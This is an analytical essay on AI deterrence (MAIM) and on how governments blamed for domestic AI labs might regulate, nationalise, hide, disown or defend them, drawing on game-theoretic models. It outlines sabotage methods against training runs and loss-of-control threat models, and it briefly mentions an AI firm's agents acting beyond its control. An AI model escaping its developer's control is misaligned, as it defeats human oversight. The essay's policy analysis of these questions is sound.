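# How host governments respond when held responsible for domestic AI firms

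## Why governments are blamed for private AI projects, and the five ways they can respond

Private companies build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. But deterrence, the practice of discouraging an act by threatening to punish it or make it futile, is mostly a matter between states. A government that sees a foreign AI company as a danger to itself has little to bargain over with the company. It is therefore likely to hold the host government (the government of the territory where the company is based and does its work) responsible for a project that the host may not have ordered, paid for or even understood. A threatening state is one that warns it will punish or sabotage such a project if the work continues.

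### How the threat works

The best-known version of AI deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) modelled loosely on nuclear mutual assured destruction. The paper's argument starts from two fears about superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to build it might, if it kept control, develop weapons that let it dominate every other state, perhaps even by neutralizing their nuclear forces. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger, including that state. Either way, rivals have a reason to stop the project, and they have to do so before it succeeds.

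Both fears are strongest about what the proposal calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. If one AI could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, a developer could make 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up research only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a lead of a few months could become too large for anyone to close.

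The rival threatens sabotage, in steps of rising severity. The first step is espionage against a developer's staff, devices and internal messages. Next is covert sabotage: stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), corrupting its training data, or causing chips to fail more often than they should. Training runs go wrong by themselves often enough that the victim may never be sure what happened. After that come open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally broader hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because the milder steps would be enough.

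The proposal also describes this standoff as already the default. Data centres are too big to hide easily, burying one multiplies the construction time by three to five, and a single unpatched flaw in an office messaging app may be enough to spy on most AI companies. A government planning a bid for dominance should therefore expect to fail, and not try. To keep the standoff from turning into a war by mistake, rivals would also explain the steps of the escalation ladder to each other, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that can tell a dangerous project from one that only runs a consumer chatbot.

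MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Nuclear states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas states following MAIM threaten a preventive attack, using sabotage or force now to stop a rival from gaining a capability later. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) acknowledge this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. False alarms are much more dangerous under MAIM because the attacker acts on a forecast.

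Critics at RAND, an American policy research institute, have objected that the threat may not deter, because a state loses its AI project whether it gives in or suffers sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection and might switch to less alarming methods. The objection seems stronger for a company than for its government, because a company has little to lose beyond its business. The top rung of the ladder extends to trade, power grids and armed forces, which the host government has to protect. This is one reason to expect threats to be aimed at the host.

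States are willing to strike private data centres. During the 2026 Iran war, Iran tried to counter military strength by causing economic damage, and CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes how exposed the Gulf's data centres were. Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline months after the strikes, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026) cites six people who said the Emirates then began quietly revising plans for a 5-gigawatt AI data centre project. The episode is good evidence that physical attack is a real option and that a host will change its plans after one. But Iran was trying to hurt its neighbours' economies, not to halt a training run,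 so the episode only weakly supports the idea that a state would risk war over what a lab might build next year.

### Why the threat goes to the host

The host government has legal power over the firm that no foreign state has, though the extent of that power varies by country. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese technology companies to cooperate with the military and the security services, according to *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26* from the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 only asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

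American courts also influence what the government can do to AI firms. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, a supply chain risk, in a dispute over whether the military could use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In August a California judge called one designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington let a parallel designation stand by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That ruling lets the government keep Anthropic's products out of defence work, but it does not let the government stop a training run. Foreign rivals may not distinguish between these two powers.

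A host government may end up owning what a firm makes even if it has no wish to direct the firm. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives this as part of the reason that a paper about reassuring America's adversaries should concentrate on the American government when companies are building the AI. The Pentagon has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, and it could later buy far more strategic capabilities from firms that stay fully independent. The paper adds that government and industry may grow closer. A threatening state can therefore believe that a company is independent and still worry that the government will buy what it builds.

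Their last reason is that adversaries may assume close links that do not exist. They cite a finding that Chinese military researchers, writing about Google DeepMind, "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities." The finding comes from *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao's 2025 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University. Xiao used a dataset of more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to study the military's reaction to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. The statistical part uses the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparison cases that the event did not affect. The Chinese military's publications on AI rose significantly after AlphaGo, which Xiao calls a "Sputnik moment." A close reading of the texts supported the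 hypothesis that the military took DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power.

This is the best direct evidence, but publications only show what military researchers were paying attention to, and those researchers don't issue threats. They could also treat a company's program as a measure of national strength without thinking that the White House ordered it. The result is more striking because DeepMind was, and still is, headquartered in London. The Chinese researchers went by the lab's ownership rather than its location, so a government can apparently be blamed for a lab that operates under another country's laws.

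American analysts likewise see little separation between Chinese firms and the state. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, says that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector." The technology encourages this view on both sides. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that when outsiders can't easily separate military from civilian uses of a technology, they find it harder to judge what its owner intends. A model that writes good software for banks may also find flaws in a rival's air defences, and calling its data centre civilian doesn't rule out military use.

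Governments have begun to deal with each other over AI problems. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on what the American side calls "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification, as Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, but it does make the two governments each other's contacts for AI incidents.

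International law sets rules on when a state must prevent people on its territory from harming other states. A government's duties under those rules are a separate question from how it behaves under pressure.

### Five responses

Suppose a company called Harrow is about to start a training run and plans to let its AI systems take over most of its research afterward. A rival state learns of the plan from intercepted messages. It tells Harrow's host government to stop the run and says it will act if nothing changes in eight weeks.

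The host might regulate Harrow, leaving it private but binding it with rules, inspections or licences. For example, the host might require a permit for any run above a certain size and keep inspectors in the building during the run. If the host refuses the permit, Harrow has to stop, but this still counts as regulation.

Under state takeover, the host government owns or directs the frontier work. Nationalization is the obvious way to do this, but a government can also take control through contracts and orders while shareholders continue to receive dividends. Takeover differs from inspection in that the government decides what Harrow builds next, so it can order a training run as well as forbid one.

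Concealment means the work continues in secret. The host moves the run to an undisclosed site and classifies the results, or it presses Harrow to stop publishing and keep quiet. Ordinary commercial secrecy doesn't qualify by itself, because the host must either hide the work or push for it to be hidden.

Disowning means that the host denies responsibility and says Harrow acted alone. This may well be true, but it may also be a cover story, and observers abroad may be unable to tell which.

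In an open defence, the host acknowledges the run, calls it legitimate and threatens to retaliate for any penalty. At present, the United States would have to partly improvise its threat of retaliation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda for securing AI, lists the lack of a clear posture for deterring attacks on American AI as a significant gap. It recommends committing to specific responses, such as sanctions, and setting them out in a detailed classified policy for officials and a deliberately vaguer statement for adversaries.

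Governments can combine these responses. A government could license Harrow and then cite the licence when defending the company in public, or take over the project and hide it, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. It could also disown Harrow and send in inspectors a few days later. But an early choice can rule out others. A government that has taken over the company can hardly claim the company acted alone, and one that has vowed to defend the training run will have trouble disowning it later.

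### Four tests of stability

In AI deterrence, an arrangement is stable when neither side gains by racing, hiding or striking first, and when a false alarm is unlikely to lead to an attack. Four questions help judge how each response affects stability.

Whether states can observe each other's AI projects well enough for deterrence is disputed. Satellites can pick out a large data centre, but the rival in the example also needs to know whether Harrow is training a better chatbot or handing over its research. Kot's point about civilian and military uses applies here too. A rival that can't tell has to guess, and may overestimate the threat.

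A minister may promise to restrain the firm but be unable to do so if a court can strike down the order or Harrow can move the work to another country. The people making the decisions also have to believe in the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that in any regime of AI deterrence there may be "someone who doesn't get the word", and a chief executive who thinks the foreign threat is a bluff would be such a person. The firm may also not fully control its own systems, as OpenAI learned from its agents in 2026.

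Can the host prove its restraint? Good behaviour today may say little about behaviour after a breakthrough, when the host would be far less constrained by other countries. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They pair it with what they call type shift: governments change, and so do the people in them. Their model puts the second problem in one line. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it has powerful AI, *c* the cost to the rival of fighting now, and *V* the rival's loss if the other side later exploits its advantage. Waiting costs the rival *pV* on average, so it holds off only if

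*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If the later loss would be twenty times as bad as a fight today, attacking is the better choice once the chance of betrayal exceeds 5%. The model covers a government's own intentions, not its control over a company, but a promise to keep Harrow in check seems open to the same doubt, since the next government might repeal the licensing law.

The numbers are less bleak when the rival is unsure such an advantage is possible, or expects to catch up. In those cases, Patell and Guest note, the reassurance can be partial and only has to last until the situation changes.

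A host government's options depend on how long the rival will wait before it feels it must act. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, has argued that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. A government can issue a denial in an afternoon, but a licensing law with trained inspectors might take a year or more. If the rival's deadline is eight weeks, the law would come too late unless the rival can see enough progress along the way to extend it.

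## A model of how a blamed government chooses

In the Harrow example, a short deadline would rule out some of the host's options but leave several open. The host would choose among those partly by guessing what the rival can find out. Political scientists and economists have built formal models of similar situations, in which one government threatens another over conduct that the first can't observe well or that a third party carries out. None of these models is about AI, and parts of them fit this case only loosely, but they help explain why a threat that looks strong enough can fail.

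### Promises that are hard to check

Because fighting hurts both sides, two governments in a dispute can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining* (Schultz 2010) explains why they may fight anyway. In its model, one state controls a policy that benefits it and harms another state, and it can change the policy on its own and in secret. The two governments first bargain over a limit on the policy. In each later period, the state that controls the policy decides whether to keep to the limit, and the harmed state decides whether to attack. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) had already divided cooperation between states into the same two stages, making a deal and then enforcing it.

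Schultz's main result is that a deal can fail even though both governments would be better off keeping it. If cheating is hard to detect, the other government's promise is worth little to the harmed state, and damaging conflict can follow. Monitoring eases the problem, as do concessions by the harmed state, which give the other government something to lose by cheating.

Schultz applied the model to governments that support rebels in another country's civil war. Such support was associated with a substantially higher risk of military disputes between the two states, and the disputes were deadlier and more likely to recur. These are correlations, and a government may arm rebels against a state it was already likely to fight. Still, they fit the model's conclusion that an agreement to stop supporting rebels is unlikely to reduce violence without monitoring or concessions. If the same holds for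 AI, a threat to sabotage Harrow would by itself get little more than a promise from the host. The rival would do better to also ask for inspectors or offer to limit its own training runs.

An AI firm differs from a rebel group in ways that mostly make the problem worse. Rebels do visible damage as they fight, but a training run may do none until it succeeds. The host also stands to gain more from a leading AI company than most governments gain from a foreign insurgency. The threat of punishing a cheat in the next period works only if there is a next period, and the rival might not get one if Harrow's run produced a decisive lead. But a government can control a company at home far more easily than a guerrilla band across the border, because the company has a registered office, bank accounts and very high electricity use.

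A government also decides for itself whether to support rebels, while Harrow might start its run without asking anyone. Wolford and Rider (2024), in *Weak sovereignty and interstate war*, add this possibility to the theory. Their model has a third player, a group of subjects (it could be a firm) that can break a deal its own government wants to keep. A foreign state demands a share *x* of whatever is in dispute. If the host government accepts, it can pay for enforcement, which creates a penalty *y* for breaking the deal. Breaking it costs the group *c* and brings a gain of *vx*, which grows as the demand gets harsher. The group therefore complies only if

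*y* ≥ *vx* − *c*.

In one illustration, *v* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1, and the group obeys without enforcement as long as the foreign state demands no more than a quarter of the total. Between a quarter and a half, given the illustration's other values, the host pays for enforcement. Above a half, it stops paying, and any agreement it signs is one it knows the group will break.

The foreign state can soften its terms enough that the host can enforce them. Wolford and Rider give the example of West Germany, which committed about 13 billion marks to housing for the Soviet troops who were leaving East Germany. The foreign state can also tolerate minor violations, or it can attack. The United States sent troops into Mexico in 1916 after Mexico's government failed to stop Pancho Villa's men from raiding a town in New Mexico. But Wolford and Rider cite work by Carter showing that using force makes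 the host's later crackdowns less effective.

In this model, the host spends less on enforcement when more of the damage falls on the foreign state. That is discouraging if the rival fears domination, since a successful run at Harrow would hurt the rival and benefit the host. It is more encouraging if the rival fears that Harrow will lose control of its system, because the host would suffer too. Militarily strong governments avoid the enforcement problem because they can insist on terms their subjects will tolerate. The United States and China are both strong, so a deal between them might hold, but perhaps only if it requires little of their companies.

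A host can also try hard and still fail. In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, Padró i Miquel and Yared model a government that relies on a local authority to prevent disturbances such as riots or terrorism. After a large disturbance, the government can't tell whether the authority was negligent or unlucky. The best policy still includes occasional costly interventions, because without them the authority would stop trying. They must be temporary, since the government will bear their cost only if it expects cooperation to resume. A rival that followed this policy would sometimes punish a host that had policed Harrow faithfully. That seems very dangerous between nuclear-armed states, and the policy also assumes a long series of encounters.

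### Threats when the culprit is uncertain

All of these models assume that the threatening state knows which government to threaten. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), which is motivated by cyberattacks, drops that assumption. Several potential attackers face one defender, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The defender sees imperfect evidence, so it may miss a real attack, perceive one that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker. It gains from retaliating against the guilty party and loses from retaliating against an innocent one.

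If the cost of mistaken retaliation is 1, the defender retaliates when its benefit from hitting a guilty suspect exceeds the probability that this suspect is innocent. An attacker that would also lose 1 from retaliation attacks when

*x* > *r*₁ − *r*₀,

where *x* is its gain from the attack, *r*₁ is its chance of suffering retaliation if it attacks, and *r*₀ is its chance if it holds back. The subtraction is important. A defender that often hits innocent parties gives them less reason to stay innocent.

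The main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. The defender suspects the first attacker more and everyone else less, so the others attack more because they can hide behind the most obvious suspect. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence did this when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

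Governments have also confused states with private individuals, in both directions. In 1998 the Pentagon first attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq, and the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2016 investigators first attributed the hacking of the Democratic National Committee to a lone Romanian, but American authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had invented him. A rival could cite either case when a host disowns its AI firm.

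Better intelligence can weaken deterrence. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, deterrence always improves when the defender has fewer false alarms or detects more attacks it can attribute. But in their hypothetical case, Iran starts to detect every Israeli attack, and the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran is then never sure enough of either suspect to retaliate, so both attack at every opportunity. Before the change, Israel attacked at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

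In another example, American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. An attack containing the code is now certain to be North Korea's, but an apparent attack without it looks more like a false alarm than before, so the United States retaliates after one only a third of the time instead of two thirds. As a result, North Korea's chance of attacking rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Something similar could happen with AI if a rival learned to read the secret contracts between AI firms and the host's defence ministry. A run with a contract would plainly be the state's, but a run without one would look more private than before, so a host that put nothing in writing would be safer.

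The defender does better if it can commit to a retaliation policy in advance. Overall, it should commit to retaliating more than it would want to afterwards, though it may do best to commit to less after very ambiguous evidence. Gaining a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender will be tempted to use it instead of a harsher one. This is a potential problem for MAIM, whose escalation ladder starts with espionage and deniable sabotage. But the model ends after one round of retaliation, so it leaves out the main advantage of mild steps, that they are less likely to start a war.

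The model fits AI firms poorly in other ways too. Its defender wants to punish only the guilty, while a state following MAIM wants to stop the run whoever ordered it. Such a state could disable Harrow's data centre without settling whether the host was involved. Doubt about the host's role should matter more for penalties aimed at the host, such as sanctions or an attack on its power grid. The model also assumes a fixed list of suspects, which is a common simplification. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) found that ten of sixteen treatments of whether to strike first assume a known set of players.

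### A constructed example

Harrow's host can serve for a simple model of the choice among the five responses. The numbers are constructed for illustration and do not come from data. The host's payoff from each response is

benefit kept − cost of the response − *qP*,

where *P* is the size of the penalty that the rival threatens and *q* is the chance that the rival imposes it.

An open defence keeps the full benefit of 100, but the penalty is certain because the host has admitted everything. A denial reduces the benefit by only 5 and averts the penalty one time in five. Hiding the run is slow and expensive, which reduces the benefit to 70, and the rival discovers and punishes it 40% of the time. Regulation halves the benefit and leaves a 20% chance of punishment, because the rival may not trust the rules. A takeover leaves 65 after compensation and delays, and there is a 70% chance that the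 rival treats it as a national weapons project and imposes the penalty.

| Response | Benefit minus cost | *q* | Payoff at *P* = 10 | at *P* = 50 | at *P* = 80 | at *P* = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open defence | 100 | 1.0 | 90 | 50 | 20 | −20 |
| Disowning | 95 | 0.8 | 87 | 55 | 31 | −1 |
| Concealment | 70 | 0.4 | 66 | 50 | 38 | 22 |
| Regulation | 50 | 0.2 | 48 | 40 | 34 | 26 |
| State takeover | 65 | 0.7 | 58 | 30 | 9 | −19 |

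When the threatened penalty is small, the host does best to defend Harrow openly. Disowning becomes the best choice at *P* = 25, concealment at 62.5, and regulation only at 100. Takeover is never best, because concealment keeps more of the benefit and carries a lower risk of punishment.

Moderate pressure can therefore produce evasion. When the threat is between 25 and 100, the host's best response is to deny responsibility or hide the work, and Harrow keeps training. A rival that raised its threat from 50 to 80 would get no more restraint and could no longer observe the training run. It might mistake the silence for compliance.

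Suppose the rival gets better at finding hidden projects, so that *q* for concealment rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Concealment is then never the best choice, and regulation becomes best at *P* = 75 instead of 100. A rise to about 0.47 would be enough to rule out concealment. But for penalties between 62.5 and 75, the host switches from concealment to disowning, which is also a form of evasion.

A takeover could let the host prove its restraint, for example by opening a government site to foreign inspectors. If this cuts *q* for takeover from 0.7 to 0.1, with concealment back at 0.4, takeover is the best choice from about *P* = 43, and neither concealment nor regulation is ever best. A smaller cut might not change the host's choice, because takeover is not best at any penalty unless its *q* falls below 0.35. A takeover that only moved the work to a closed military site, without such proof, would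 leave *q* unchanged or raise it.

If the rival instead punished the host with the same probability whatever the host did, the term *qP* would be equal for all five responses and cancel out of the comparison. Open defence would then be best however large the threat. The host changes its behaviour only if the rival treats some responses better than others, as with the subtraction in Baliga and colleagues' model.

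### What the example leaves out

Researchers have studied whether real governments switch responses in this order when pressed over militants, banks and hackers. The example has a single decision maker who weighs the advantages and disadvantages of each response, but a real government also has to stay in power. A foreign ultimatum could make regulation look like surrender. Regulating would then do the government more political damage as *P* rose, and the host might never switch. A public already frightened of AI could have the opposite effect, by giving ministers a popular reason to do what the rival wanted.

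Harrow has no choices in the example either. In practice it could sue, delay or move its researchers abroad, and any of these would reduce what the host gets from regulation. Each 10-point reduction adds 50 to the penalty needed to make regulation the best choice, so a credible threat to relocate could help the firm a lot. Relocation would also give the rival a different government to threaten.

*q* combines the chance of catching a guilty host with the chance of punishing a compliant one, so it does not show the rival's mistakes separately. If false alarms raised *q* for regulation from 0.2 to 0.35, regulation would not beat concealment until *P* reached 400. If the rival instead became better at sparing hosts that regulate, and *q* for regulation fell to 0.1, regulation would beat concealment once *P* reached about 67. In this example, sparing those hosts more reliably encourages restraint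 more than the better detection of hidden projects does. The example also treats *P* and *q* as fixed, although the rival decides whether to attack and may not dare to carry out its largest threats.

A host can also combine responses. It might license Harrow's commercial models and invite inspectors to watch them while a secret run continued elsewhere. Suppose this kept 65 of the benefit and the visible rules calmed the rival enough to lower *q* to 0.25. The mixture would be the best choice from about *P* = 55 to 300, well past the point where the host would otherwise have regulated in earnest. The rival could then learn very little from a licensing law unless inspectors could also look for undeclared sites.

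## Regulation and state takeover: the strategic arguments

Of the five responses, only regulation and state takeover give the host a way to stop Harrow's training run. The run continues if the host only hides it, disowns it or defends it. A rival that mainly wants the run to end should therefore prefer that the host regulate Harrow or take it over. But a government with the power to stop the run can usually also let it continue, and the rival has to judge from abroad which it intends.

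### What licences and inspections offer

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how rules for training runs might become stricter over time. At first, a company would only have to notify the government before any run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, usually 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later it would have to make a structured case that the run is safe, and eventually it may need permission, as it would for a rocket launch. Large data centres would send auditors anonymized usage reports. Auditors might also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared run, but it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

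A company that refused to take part could not buy the newest chips in bulk. The host government could therefore block a training run before it started as well as halt one in progress. Belfield expects regulators to deal with only five to ten very large companies.

The host receives all this information, but the rival learns something too. It can read the published rules to see what the host forbids, and a refused permit is likely to make the news. Spies would also find it easier to target one regulator's files than those of ten separate companies, which in this unusual case may be good for stability.

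Incident reports help with the fear that Harrow will lose control of its system. If Harrow has to tell its government within hours that a model has escaped, the government can warn the rival before the rival hears of it from spies. Governments have built fast warning systems before. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time that critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Incident reports do less to address the fear of domination, because a company has no incident to report when a model works better than expected. The rules would also have to make companies report dangerous capabilities, a requirement Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for a government project.

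The host's control over Harrow depends on training runs continuing to need enormous data centres. Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread a run across many sites. The full set of institutions may also take years or decades to build. In eight weeks, Harrow's host could probably put a few officials in the building and order the company to give notice of its runs.

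### Why a rival might not believe the rules

A rival that has read Harrow's licence still has to believe that the powerful systems it knows about are as harmless as the host says, and that there are no others. Patell and Guest think both claims are hard to verify. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so the host would have to show that nobody had altered the model since its last test. Ruling out unknown systems might require tracking large numbers of chips across the country.

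Belfield proposes an international agency that would monitor each country's regulator. Only countries with rules certified by the agency could import advanced chips. This would give the rival an indirect view of Harrow, but losing chip imports is a weak penalty for a country that controls the chip supply. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors, which could read code on site and report only whether the facility was building a destabilizing model. That would protect Harrow's trade secrets, though they call the idea speculative.

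Good regulation can also make a company harder for rival governments to monitor. Belfield wants firms to move toward security that could keep out a foreign intelligence service. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a standoff based on sabotage largely requires security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. If Harrow's host secures the company against spies, the rival can no longer monitor the training run just as the host claims to be restraining it. The host would have to offer inspections to compensate.

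A government can also revoke its rules, so they may not reassure a rival for long. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked it about fifteen months later, in January 2025.

A licensing law for companies may not cover the government's own work. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology through Special Access Programs. Patell and Guest explain that for some of these, it can limit its reporting to a few senior members and staff of the relevant committees in Congress. Most of Congress might not know about an AI weapon developed in such a programme, so a foreign government couldn't rule one out by reading the licensing law. Patell and Guest suggest closing this exception for AI-derived programmes, but they warn that doing so could signal that new weapons were coming.

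### Promises and the price of breaking them

In international relations, a costly signal is an action whose cost reveals something about a government's intentions or changes its later incentives. Patell and Guest apply the idea to governments that might gain overwhelming power from AI. Such a government can tie its hands by making it costly to break its word later. A public promise does this if voters or foreign governments would punish the leader who broke it. The government can also take on a sunk cost, which it never recovers, or instalments that fall due whatever it does. It can also take on a reducible cost, which it recovers by keeping its promise.

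Sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint here. Suppose, for example, that avoiding an attack is worth 10 to any host, and that an aggressive host also expects to gain 50 by dominating its rivals later. A restrained host would spend up to 10 to look restrained, but an aggressive one would spend up to 60. The aggressive host will match whatever the restrained host spends, so the rival learns nothing from the spending, whether it is done all at once or in instalments.

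Tying hands could separate the two hosts, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeded 50. Because of the power-shift problem, the penalty would have to hurt even after the breakthrough, when a dominant state might no longer care how other countries treated it. Voters might not mind that their leaders had deceived an adversary, especially if the country had gained from it. Patell and Guest conclude that the damage to a government's reputation is real but probably too small by itself.

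A promise that Harrow won't start its run should be easier to believe than a promise to behave well after acquiring powerful AI. If the host breaks the earlier promise, the rival can still respond, because the balance of power hasn't shifted yet. Voters who fear AI also have their own reasons to punish a government that scraps a licensing law, whatever they think of the rival. Delaying the run is also a better signal than spending money, because delay probably hurts an aggressive host more than a restrained one by eroding the lead the aggressive host wants. But these advantages disappear if the rival can't detect a breach until the run is over.

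The type-shift problem weakens promises too. A single close election, or leaders who grow more ambitious as dominance gets closer, could raise the chance of betrayal enough that the rival attacks. A statute should be more credible than an executive order because a new president can't repeal it alone. Patell and Guest also see some value in constant diplomacy, which gives the rival up-to-date evidence of what the government wants.

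Patell and Guest's most concrete idea for a reducible cost is to put chips in escrow. The United States would house many of its AI chips in a country where it had little control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Harrow's host could do the same with some of Harrow's chips. Deciding how many chips were enough would be hard, and a government with powerful AI might take them back. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept this arrangement today.

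### What a takeover would change

A state can take over frontier AI work in several ways, and a rival may react differently to each. One is to take shares and perhaps board seats, but a government can own half of Harrow and still let its managers run it as before. The state then has an owner's interest in Harrow's success without yet directing the frontier work.

A government can also direct AI development without owning the firms. Under the Defense Production Act, the American president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of scarce supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government could use these powers to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether courts and Congress would allow this is disputed.

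Belfield proposes a multinational project in which the United States, its allies and the companies would work as partners, starting with a pilot and gradually absorbing the remaining frontier projects. Belfield argues that this could be more legitimate and less adversarial than a purely national project. The proposal plans for agreements with adversaries only in the last phase.

The argument that takeover is stabilizing is mostly about control. In Wolford and Rider's model, deals fail because a group inside the country can break them and the host won't do what is needed to stop it. If the host runs Harrow, the rival has one party to bargain with, and that party can halt the training run by telling its own staff to stop. Harrow can't sue to keep a run going if the government already decides what it trains, although its researchers can still resign. Barnett and Scher list the ability to apply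 safeguards centrally and less spread of dangerous models among the advantages of a national project.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes what such a project would need to be safe, without taking a position on whether to create one. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to refuse new training runs. Both leaders and technical staff could order an emergency pause. A geopolitics division would track foreign projects and prepare for threats of military action, and another group would develop ways to verify an international agreement. A rival would have good reason to welcome a project built like this, because the rival would have officials to call and the project could be paused within hours.

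But these are internal arrangements, and the rival would find them as hard to observe as a licensing regime. The rival also couldn't infer the host's intentions from its control over Harrow, because a government that can quickly stop the firm can just as easily give it all of the country's chips.

### The Manhattan Project argument

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across cognitive tasks. Supporters of a race argue that the first country to build superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, so a democracy should build it first.

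Hendrycks and colleagues call this the monopoly strategy and expect it to fail. They imagine the government sending chips to a desert compound staffed by top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily spot the compound, and China, which would have both fears behind MAIM, could attack it before the work was done.

Hendrycks and colleagues set out the possible outcomes of a "Superintelligence Manhattan Project" in a branching diagram. In one path, the United States pulls ahead of China, escapes sabotage and keeps control of an intelligence recursion, but ends up with neither superintelligence nor a decisive weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China treats the attempt as a severe escalation. They consider extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a project and human extinction the worst.

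In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises used to justify a race to superintelligence, but argue that those premises defeat the case for racing. If superintelligence would be as decisive as supporters of a race believe, and governments know this and act rationally to survive, a rival may decide that a limited attack is less dangerous than letting an American project finish.

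The United States could avoid this risk in only three situations. The first is that its rivals don't understand what superintelligence means, but then they aren't racing and there is no need to beat them. The second is that the project stays secret, which seems unlikely given its power use, supply chains and unusual movements of researchers. The third is that rivals think they can win, but that requires a race so close that the United States could lose it. Better security would keep rivals from copying the work and keeping up, but it would also give them more reason to attack, and concentrating the project behind that security would give them a single target.

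Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *r* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*r* on average and racing is worth 1 + *r*, so a state should hold back if

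*r* > 1/9.

*Against racing to AGI* presents the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone racer gets 4 and mutual restraint gives each side only 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Much of the dispute is about whether a lone racer would really do better than under mutual restraint, which depends on how likely the race is to end in war or loss of control. Even in a trust dilemma, where each side does best if both hold back, the payoffs affect how confident a state must be in the other side's restraint before it holds back too. If the lone racer in Katzke and Futerman's illustration got 9 instead of 2, that confidence would need to be more than 50%.

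If Beijing read an American takeover as the start of a race, it would lower its estimate of *r* and might therefore start racing, even though it would have preferred not to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on *The Manhattan Trap*, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

These arguments are strong against a government that races but weaker against state control itself. If the rival believed Harrow could build superintelligence by itself, it would have nearly the same reason to attack a private run. A takeover adds more money and chips, better security, and the appearance of a national decision. A takeover that visibly shut down the run would add few of these dangers.

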